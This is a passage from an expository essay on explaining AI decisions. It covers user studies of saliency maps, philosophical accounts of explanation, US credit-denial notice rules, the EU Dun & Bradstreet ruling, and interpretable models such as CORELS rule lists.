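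*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person studied 15 pictures in three batches, along with the network's answers, and most people also saw heat maps from one of six methods. After each batch, they predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without any maps. This mattered because a map can give away the answer without teaching anything about the network.

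In one task, a network had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last batch, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Maps helped less with a network that classified leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. None of the six methods helped in the remaining task, where the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Some people saw a dummy map that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and was unrelated to the network. They did slightly worse than people without maps in the husky and fox tasks, so the benefit in the husky task did not come just from having something extra to look at.

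Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when users need to know what the network found as well as where. People can easily infer the rule if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, they still have to work out what about the ears matters. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The usual measure of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help. The explanation fits the results well, but it is tentative because there were only three tasks.

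In the husky task, people learned the network's rule from saliency maps, which suggests that the maps convey something about how a network decides. However, people also had 15 pictures and the network's answer to each, and they supplied the rule themselves, much as the owner could tell the two house programs apart with a second list. When Fel and colleagues tried CRAFT on the same kind of test, it helped significantly in two of three scenarios, so naming concepts did not remove the difficulty in every scenario.

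*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used meaningless wiggly curves so that people could not rely on prior knowledge, as they can with pictures of animals. Each curve had either a peak or a valley added at a random place, and a simulated AI's answer depended on which of the two it was. The random wiggles also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed a heat map to know where to look. A perfectly correct map marked the right stretch of the curve but did not show that the AI was distinguishing peaks from valleys. The 200 participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 test rounds without it.

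With perfectly correct maps, people predicted 69% of the AI's answers on average, when guessing would have given 50%. The 51 participants in this group were split between people who did very well and people who were close to guessing, and 23 of them got at least 16 of the 20 test rounds right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule afterwards, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. When the researchers shifted the maps so that only 70% of the highlighted stretch was correct, the average fell to 54% and nobody scored above 75%. Even so, 40% of the people in that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

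This experiment comes close to directly testing the premise about attributions, because the maps showed exactly which parts of the input mattered but not how the computation used them. That information was enough for fewer than half the participants, even though the rule was simple and they had feedback while they practised. The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show how much the maps helped. Some of the people who predicted well may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words.

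Readers may misread the scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people sentences in which redder words were supposedly more important to a model, and asked them to rate the importance of one word in each. The colours were random. Colour strength had the largest effect on the ratings, as intended, but participants also rated words as more important if they were longer, up to about eight letters, or had strong positive or negative associations. One participant gave a red full stop 3 out of 7 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. The word-length effect also appeared in a German version and in a version with real integrated gradients scores. It disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, so designers can fix part of this problem without changing the attribution.

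Newer experiments often replace the human participants with a language model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had one model predict three smaller models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. For each prediction, it was given the smaller model's answer to another question about the same passage. Telling the predictor which sentence had most influenced that answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Telling it only the most influential word changed that share by at most about one point in either direction. Giving it the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share most, by 18 to 24 points.

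These gains don't all come from learning about the particular model being predicted. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it about the other two models, the reasoning still raised accuracy by an average of 18 points, compared with 24 when the question was about the model that wrote it. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. Naming an influential sentence might help for the same reason, since it directs the predictor to a useful part of the text. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models used as predictors can predict without using the explanation, so their scores are weaker evidence about explanations than the results from human participants.

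## Whether naming a cause counts as an explanation, in philosophy and in law

Suppose the owner asks why the program valued the house at $400,000 and is told "area and quality". That reply may explain the valuation even though nobody could price another house from it, depending on what an explanation has to include. In criticizing saliency maps, Rudin assumes that an explanation has to include how the program used the information. Philosophers disagree about that assumption, and US credit law and EU data protection law also differ on it.

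### An account on which the list is enough

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that people explain an event whenever they give some information about its causal history. That history includes everything the event depended on, everything those things depended on, and so on. In Lewis's example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless. If one person blames the tyre and another blames the drink, Lewis thinks they can agree completely about the causal history and still pick out different parts of it because they have different purposes.

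The program's estimate is an event too, and the entries for area and grade were among its causes. If the file had recorded 2,000 square feet, the program would have produced a different number. "Area and quality" therefore gives the owner some information about the causal history of the estimate, and by Lewis's standard that is enough to explain it.

Lewis would accept even less as explanatory. He counts negative information, so "your surname played no part" would tell the owner something about why the estimate came out as it did. He also finds some information in the old joke in which a doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor has at least ruled out that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. The equivalent for the house would be "the program values houses like yours highly", which rules out little more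 than the possibility that a clerk typed in the figure by hand.

Lewis can accept so little as an explanation because he separates whether something explains an event from how well it does so. He lists seven ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory, and sees no point in arguing over whether a bad one should be called an explanation. One defect is that the information, though true, rules out few of the ways the event might have come about. Another is that the possibilities it leaves open are too different from one another. "Area and quality" has both defects, since it fits a program that adds, one that multiplies and one that looks up each combination in a table. Lewis could accept nearly everything Rudin says about saliency maps and still count them as explanations, though poor ones.

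On Lewis's account, the computation is also only the last part of a causal history that includes the past sales from which the program got its multiplier of 20 and the people who chose those sales. An owner who has the whole formula for getting from the file to $400,000 still knows nothing about those sales or people, just as the appraiser's client does not know where the $90 a square foot came from. Lewis writes that possible answers to most why-questions are "all partial, but some are more partial than others". On this view, the formula is a much larger part of the answer than the list, but a list does not become an explanation at any particular length.

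One objection is that Lewis's account counts almost anything as an explanation. Lewis accepts that the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother is part of the causal history of the crash, though he doubts that anyone would have a reason to mention it. "Because the computer was switched on" would likewise explain the valuation. A philosopher can accept this and ask instead whether the explanation is a good one. It would be a bigger problem for a legislature that wanted to give people a right to an explanation, because a company could satisfy Lewis's definition without telling them anything useful.

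Dorothy Edgington (1990), in *Explanation, Causation and Laws*, holds that to explain something is to make it intelligible. Lewis thinks a requirement like this adds nothing, because understanding why an event happened may just mean having information about its causes. The disagreement affects how one would test an explanation. If the aim is understanding, what people can do with an explanation is better evidence than whether they say they understand. Baer and colleagues found that many people who had studied partly wrong heat maps believed they understood an AI whose answers they could barely predict.

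### What stricter accounts require

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that an explanation is an argument. Its premises state some particular conditions and at least one general law, and its conclusion is that the event occurred. *The Inferential View of Scientific Explanation*, a set of lecture notes, distinguishes three varieties by how much confidence the premises justify in the conclusion. The house program always gives the same answer to the same file, so the strictest variety is available:

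- The file records an area of 3 and a grade of 5.
- For every file, the program's estimate is 100 + 20 × area × grade.
- Therefore the estimate for this file is 400.

The general premise serves as a law in the explanation, although it describes one program rather than nature. "Area and quality" indicates the subject matter of the first premise but omits the second. In a 1942 essay on historical writing, Hempel called this sort of incomplete explanation an explanation sketch, a rough indication of the relevant conditions and laws that further research would have to fill in. He thought most of the explanations historians give are sketches. A sketch like "area and quality" is still useful because researchers can use it to decide where to look.

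On a related view, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, given the circumstances. Wesley Salmon calls this the modal conception of explanation and attributes it to the philosopher D. H. Mellor. The formula shows that the estimate had to be $400,000, while the list doesn't rule out any other price.

Hempel's account has a well-known problem with direction. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The house program has the same problem. Given an estimate of 400 and a grade of 5, the formula implies that the area is 3,000 square feet. This argument is as valid as the one above and uses the same general premise, but the estimate doesn't explain the size of the house. Many philosophers concluded that an explanation must also run from causes to effects. The equation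 alone doesn't show which way that is, but the list adds this information by identifying area and quality as inputs.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that an explanation shows how an outcome depends on other factors, so that people can use it to work out what would have happened if those factors had been different. He means changes to one factor that do not disturb the others. With a program, someone can easily make such a change by editing one entry in the file and running the program again. From "area and quality", the owner learns that some change to either entry would alter the estimate, but not by how much or in which direction. From Shapley values of 90 and 50, the owner can also work out what the estimate would have been if both entries had matched the neighbour's. With the formula, the owner can work out the estimate for any change to the entries. Of all these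 accounts, Woodward's comes closest to Rudin's complaint, because it requires an explanation mainly to show the pattern of dependence.

But different computations can produce the same pattern of dependence. A second program could use repeated addition instead of multiplying area by grade. For a house with area 3 and grade 5, it would add 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 to get 15, then continue as before. For whole-number grades, the two programs give the same price for every house, so the owner's questions about what the price would have been with different inputs have the same answers under both. A printed table of areas, grades and prices would also answer those questions. An owner who would be content with the table wants to know how the price depends on the inputs and isn't particularly interested in the steps.

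Philosophers known as mechanists do ask about the steps. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change. A mechanistic explanation of the house program would identify the parts that read the file, multiply and add, and show how they connect. The program that adds repeatedly instead of multiplying produces the same prices by a different mechanism. "Area and quality" names the mechanism's inputs but none of its parts. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks are looking for this kind of explanation.

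Whether someone needs the mechanism depends on what they want explained. "She smoked for forty years" can explain why a particular patient has lung cancer, but not why smoking causes cancer. Similarly, "area and quality" is a reasonable first answer to an owner asking about one house, but not to an economist who asks why the program assigns a higher price to space in well-built houses.

### Why this price rather than another

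Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that people can use the same why-question to ask for different things, depending on the alternatives they have in mind. Lewis agrees that people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and gives his 1979 visit to Melbourne as an example. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His fondness for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the others, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

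Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, quote a rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the events that led to the second not happening.

Lipton's rule gives different verdicts on "area and quality" depending on what the owner is really asking:

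| Why $400,000 rather than ... | What the answer must cite |
|---|---|
| $260,000, the estimate for the neighbour's house? | Area and quality |
| $380,000, the estimate for a house of 2,800 square feet and grade 5? | Area only |
| $410,000 for the owner's own house? | The program's rule |

The reply is right for the neighbour's house, which is both smaller and less well built. It is partly wrong for the 2,800-square-foot house, which has the same grade. It doesn't help with the last question, because the owner's house would have the same area and grade whether the program priced it at $400,000 or $410,000, and only the rule could have been different. Naming inputs can be a complete answer when the question compares two cases, but explaining why one case got this result instead of another requires describing how the program used the inputs.

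This helps explain why attributions seem adequate to some people and empty to others. The reference input of an attribution is a contrast. If the reference house has the same area as the owner's, area gets a score of zero, as it should under Lipton's rule. An attribution with a sensible, stated reference therefore answers a real question. Integrated gradients with a black reference picture answers the question of why the network responded differently to this photograph than to a black rectangle, which few users would think to ask. Why the network chose "husky" rather than "flute" is a question like the last one in the table, because it concerns two results for one picture.

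Philosophers disagree about how much contrasts matter in explanation. As Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge, David-Hillel Ruben doubts that every causal explanation involves a contrast, and thinks that traditional theories could accommodate contrasts anyway. The evidence that contrasts matter to ordinary people is stronger. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that people typically ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect to hear one or two causes rather than all of them, and treat explaining as a conversation in which they can ask for more. "Area and quality" would be a good way to open such a conversation, but a printed list gives the reader no way to ask for more.

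### Simplified explanations as models of a model

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most methods for explaining AI systems produce something closer to a scientific model than to an everyday explanation. They compare these methods to Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely because they know it fails at very large and very small scales. A simplified account of a complicated program can be similarly useful to an expert who knows where it stops being accurate, but a layperson who does not know this may mistake it for a description of how the program works in general.

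An example from Miller illustrates what a simple set of importance scores loses. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings concludes that it is a bee. If it has three wings, they will assume it is a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. The importance of wings thus depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs, which one score for wings and one for legs cannot express.

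Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to give people an altered version of their own case that would have had a different result. One way to find such a case is to solve

min over c, max over λ of: λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where x is the original file, c is the altered file, f is the program and T is the desired result. The first term penalises altered files whose result differs from T, and λ grows until the penalty is decisive. The second term, d, measures how far the altered file is from the original, so the search favours small changes.

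Suppose the owner wants to know what would have produced an estimate of $420,000. With the multiplying program, either 3,200 square feet at grade 5 or about 2,670 square feet at grade 6 would have produced it. Which of these is the smaller change depends on how d weighs a square foot against a grade. Someone has to choose that weighting, much as someone has to choose the reference input for an attribution. The resulting statement is exactly true of the program and needs no simplified model.

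The owner also learns something from it about how the program uses area. The adding program from earlier would require about 3,220 square feet at grade 5, although the owner's house has the same Shapley values under that program. But one altered file adds only one data point, which is not enough for the owner to recover the formula. Mittelstadt and colleagues recognise that the person may not care about the altered case. They also warn that whoever chooses the explanation can use it to discourage a challenge. For instance, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a much higher income would have changed the result, without mentioning that correcting an old address would have too.

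Will Fleisher is more favourable to simplified explanations. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), he argues that they could provide real understanding of AI systems, even though the simple model that supplies them works differently from the black box. Some object that this difference makes an after-the-fact explanation a mere rationalisation. Fleisher replies that scientists routinely learn from models that misdescribe their subjects. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure.

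The formula that LIME fitted near the owner's house is a good candidate:

400 + 100 × (area − 3) + 60 × (grade − 5)

The formula misdescribes the program, which multiplies area by grade. But an owner who used it to predict the effect of correcting the area to 3,100 square feet would get the correct value, $410,000. For the much larger mansion, its prediction is $60,000 too low. Fleisher could agree with Mittelstadt and colleagues about both results, since they differ mainly in how optimistic they are. The main practical concern is whether the owner knows that the formula works only for values close to those of the owner's house.

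Fleisher's defence works against Rudin's charge that such explanations are unfaithful, but not against the charge that a list of inputs leaves out how the program used them. LIME's formula is false but informative about how area and grade affect the price. "Area and quality" isn't false, so it doesn't need the defence, and calling it an idealisation would not make it more informative. The defence also doesn't cover simplifications that falsify the very thing the person is asking about, as Rudin's imitation model would for a defendant who wanted to know whether the program used race.

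Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three things a person might know about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the overall procedure, such as the rule that multiplies area by grade. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that procedure, such as by repeated addition. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware.

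An owner might have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Even if the makers published the formula, the owner might not know that the program read an out-of-date file on the day of the valuation. Someone who watched that run could catch the mistake without knowing the formula. A list of influential inputs gives a little functional transparency, and some run transparency if it includes the recorded values. Such a list is therefore better suited to finding a wrong entry than to disputing the rule, and US lenders use lists in much the same way.

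### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

When a US lender turns down an application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to give the applicant specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, asks for the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender does not have to describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time.

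This clearly rejects the view that an explanation must cover how the decision-maker used the information. An applicant can infer that length of residence counted against them, but not how long would have been enough. However, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. When a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors that person reviewed. A lender would break these rules if its explanation came from an imitation model and named an input that the real model never used.

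Lenders still have some choice about which factors to call principal. For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average among people who only just passed. Or it may compare the applicant with the average among everyone who applied. In this invented example, an applicant needed 45 points and got 22:

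| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 26 | 28 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 20 | 35 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 16 points on income and 8 on residence, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 18 points on income and 23 on residence, so residence is the main reason. Each group serves as a reference input, and as with the reference houses, changing it changes the ranking but not the score. Here the lender would probably list both factors. In a system with twenty factors, the choice of group could determine which ones the applicant hears about, since the CFPB advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

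The CFPB once gave lenders that use AI more detailed guidance in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which told them not to tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item was not the real reason. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. An earlier circular, 2022-03, said that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use models they don't sufficiently understand.

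Neither circular required lenders to explain how a factor affected the decision. The CFPB acknowledged in a footnote to the 2023 circular that lenders need not do this, and argued that it was therefore even more important to name the factor precisely. That makes sense if the aim is to help people spot errors and discrimination. But the bureau also wanted notices to help people improve their credit, and a precise name is often not enough for that. For example, someone who learns that "length of residence" counted against them still cannot tell whether to apply again in six months or in five years.

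The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the 2023 circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. In a Federal Register notice, the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011, effective 12 May 2025. *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the CFPB's website, includes both circulars.

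The withdrawal had a limited effect because the 2023 circular was a policy statement that, by its own terms, imposed no legal requirements. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary were separate from it, and in August 2026 the commentary still contained the sentence about "how or why". A lender that uses a neural network must therefore still give accurate and specific principal reasons, but it can no longer rely on the bureau's examples of what counts as specific.

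Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that it will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to give them a way to correct mistakes. This should make it easier to find a wrong entry that was not among the top four. But a complete list does not by itself show which entries mattered, so customers might have more to check and less idea of where to start.

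### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a refusal of this kind in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good.

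CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

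The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result, according to the English text of the judgment on BAILII, a free archive of court decisions. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. If the real assessment differed from the one based on equal weighting, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it arrived at the real one. This requires much more than the American rule, which a lender could have satisfied by naming two or three factors.

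In the English version of paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand "which of his or her personal data have been used". A translation of the German judgment by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, adds that the person must also understand in what way the data were used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an English press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, likewise includes "how they have been used". The German text is the authentic one because German was the language of the case, and the English version also requires an explanation of the procedure elsewhere in the judgment. A list of inputs is therefore not enough, though someone who read only paragraph 61 in English might conclude that it was.

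The Court did not ask for the whole computation either. It ruled that a company cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. A neural network's makers therefore could not satisfy the GDPR by sending a customer billions of numbers, even though those numbers would contain the complete computation. The house program's formula, with a sentence or two about what it means, might well be acceptable, because it fits on one line and the Court objected to complex formulas.

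For assessments like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the house, that might mean telling the owner that the estimate would have been $390,000 with 2,900 square feet, or $340,000 with grade 4. This is close to what Woodward asks of an explanation, and to the altered cases that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. It has the same weakness, because a company could choose changes that reveal little. Under the judgment, national courts decide whether a particular explanation is good enough, and they could ask for more examples.

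The company claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. So a simple model that is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret may not stay opaque, at least to a judge.

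The right that CK used is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some cases in which a person makes the final decision. It applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on another person, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but not valuing houses. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides this right.

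"Main elements of the decision" is vaguer than "the procedure and principles actually applied". A bank could argue that the main elements are the most important factors, so an American-style list would be enough. An applicant could reply that an explanation is hardly meaningful if it leaves out how those factors led to a refusal, and could cite the reasoning in CK's case, although that judgment interprets a different law.

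The Act as adopted in 2024 makes Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The provisions to postpone included the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but the proposal did not list Article 86 among them. Article 86 depends on those rules, so if they start later than it does, it is unclear who could use the right it grants in the meantime.

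## Models whose computation a person can follow

A company whose model fits on one line can explain it by publishing the formula. Anyone who applies the formula correctly gets the model's answer, even for a new case. The house program's formula is 100 + 20 × area × grade, so a house of 2,500 square feet and grade 6 comes to 100 + 20 × 2.5 × 6 = 400, or $400,000. A list of scores would not be enough to work out this price, because the adding program has the same scores but would give $405,000.

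### Following the whole model, its parts or its training

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguishes three things a person might be able to follow. A model is simulatable if someone can work through every step from the inputs to the result in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns what a person can understand about the training method, such as whether it is certain to arrive at a single best model.

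A model can have one of these properties without the others. If a formula adds up 500 features of a house, an owner could look up the price of a bathroom but would be unlikely to work out the total by hand. Lipton adds that human beings have none of the three properties. A client can follow the sums that an appraiser writes down but not what happens in the appraiser's brain.

Understanding a model's parts can also give false confidence. In Lipton's example, a formula for flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who saw a positive weight without checking the other inputs could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

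### Predicting re-arrest with four rules

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. Rudin is one of the authors. They applied it to 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. A typical list reads:

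1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Rule 1 applies to a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, so it predicts a new charge. A 30-year-old woman with two prior offences meets none of the first three conditions, so rule 4 predicts no new charge.

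Both can also work out what would change the prediction. The man's clean record does not help him, because rule 1 ignores it, but his prediction would change on his twenty-first birthday. It would also change if he were a woman, and he might reasonably object to a rule that depends on sex. The woman can see that if a clerk had recorded two offences too many for her, correcting the error would change her prediction.

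CORELS looks for the list that minimises

fraction of people misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules

where the final "otherwise" doesn't count as a rule. An extra rule therefore has to correct the prediction for at least 0.5% of the people in the training data to be worth including. The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, which allow more than 1.7 million ordered lists of three, but it can skip most of them. As a list gets longer, the mistakes made by its existing rules and the penalty for having them never go away. Once those alone exceed the total for the best complete list so far, CORELS discards every list that starts the same way. When it has nothing left to check, the researchers know that no list made from those conditions does better on the training data.

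They then tested the lists on people left out of the training data, repeating the process ten times. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Neither result is impressive, since about 46% of the people were charged again and predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time. A list that used only age and prior offences also did about as well as COMPAS.

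CORELS had the advantage of learning from data on people in the same county, whereas experts had designed COMPAS by hand. But on this problem, more complicated methods trained on the same data, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, did no better than the rule lists. The answers to COMPAS's more than 130 questions did not improve the predictions either.

The extra questions also create more chances for mistakes. Rudin supposes that clerks get 1% of entries wrong. If the errors were independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

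A readable model isn't necessarily fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for black people than for white people. No CORELS list used race, even when the researchers made it available. Because the rules were visible, the researchers could suggest that the gap arose because the black people in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on record, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white people. People can then debate whether a court should use age and criminal record.

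### Whether readable models predict less accurately

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Rudin and colleagues accept that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, but they deny that there is a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They think developers should not assume this trade-off before trying to build an interpretable model.

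Different methods tend to perform similarly on structured data, where each input means something by itself, such as a person's age or number of late payments. In 2018 a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize. Rudin also argues that developers who can read a model can use it to find mistakes in their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

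Rudin's more theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Because data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. An accurate and simple model is therefore likely in many cases but not guaranteed, because on some problems every model in the set might be too intricate for a person to follow.

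Developers can look for signs of a large Rashomon set by training several different kinds of model and seeing whether many of them tie for the best accuracy. The statistics blogger Jessica quotes this suggestion from a colleague in *Not being able to say why you see a 2*. If many models tie, an untried simple model may well match them. A commenter on the post had been using forest models to estimate the fire risk from electric poles and wires. The commenter then tried logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and it performed just as well.

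Lipton is more cautious about giving up predictive power. A hospital that chose a transparent model to win doctors' trust might provide worse care than it could have with an opaque one. He also points out that simple models sometimes need complicated inputs to perform as well as complex models. In one of his studies, linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with heavily processed inputs, which made the individual parts of the models harder to understand.

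*XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods on seven structured data sets, using a score from 0 to 1. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored within 0.05 of XGBoost, a popular black-box method. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower. So the old, simple methods are often good enough, but a developer who used them without checking would sometimes lose a lot of accuracy.

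Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. They included no black boxes, so the comparison cannot measure what is lost by using an interpretable model instead of one. For predicting quantities such as prices, two flexible methods usually did best, one that adds up a separate curve for each input and one that searches for a formula. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently ahead. Methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

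Newer interpretable methods have come closer to the accuracy of the best black boxes, but they rely on large neural networks that nobody can follow. KernelICL, from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), predicts by giving visible weights to past cases. Its average accuracy on 55 data sets was within 0.12 percentage points of a black-box version of the same network. A reader can see how much each past case counted but can't follow how the network set the weights.

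The system in Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum's *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) instead builds a new linear formula for every case. It first fits one formula to the whole data set. It then uses a large pretrained network to find similar past cases, fits a correction to the first formula's errors on those cases, and adds the two formulas. The system trailed the pretrained network by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost, another popular black-box method, in 266 of 386 evaluations.

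This formula produces the prediction, whereas LIME's only approximates a model, so a house owner could check the arithmetic exactly. But the neighbour's house would get a different formula, which the owner could not work out without the network, while someone with the CORELS rules needs nothing else to predict the next case. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions in the formula do not explain how the inputs affected the choice of similar cases.

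The meaning of "interpretable" changes even more with images and text. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage there, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. They argue that developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Rudin's main example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. Steerling-8B, the language model with built-in explanations, offers something similar for text, but it has 8 billion parameters, so nobody could calculate its answers by hand.

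The evidence for Rudin's claim is therefore strong if an interpretable model only has to reveal some of its reasoning. If a person must be able to run the model without a computer, the claim holds for some structured data, such as the Florida records, but not for all of it. One of Rudin's policy proposals would work under either definition. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem, so that others could judge whether the difference in accuracy justified using the black box.

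### Pricing apartments with the formula in view

Even when a readable model is just as accurate, people may not make better decisions with it. The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which had 3,800 participants in total, tested this directly. The simpler of their two models was:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The other model added six inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, whether or not they could see the formula, and the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all of the apartments. Any difference in people's estimates therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

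In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before seeing it. Seeing the two-input formula helped, but people who saw the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. Eight multiplications and a sum were apparently too much for someone pricing a dozen apartments.

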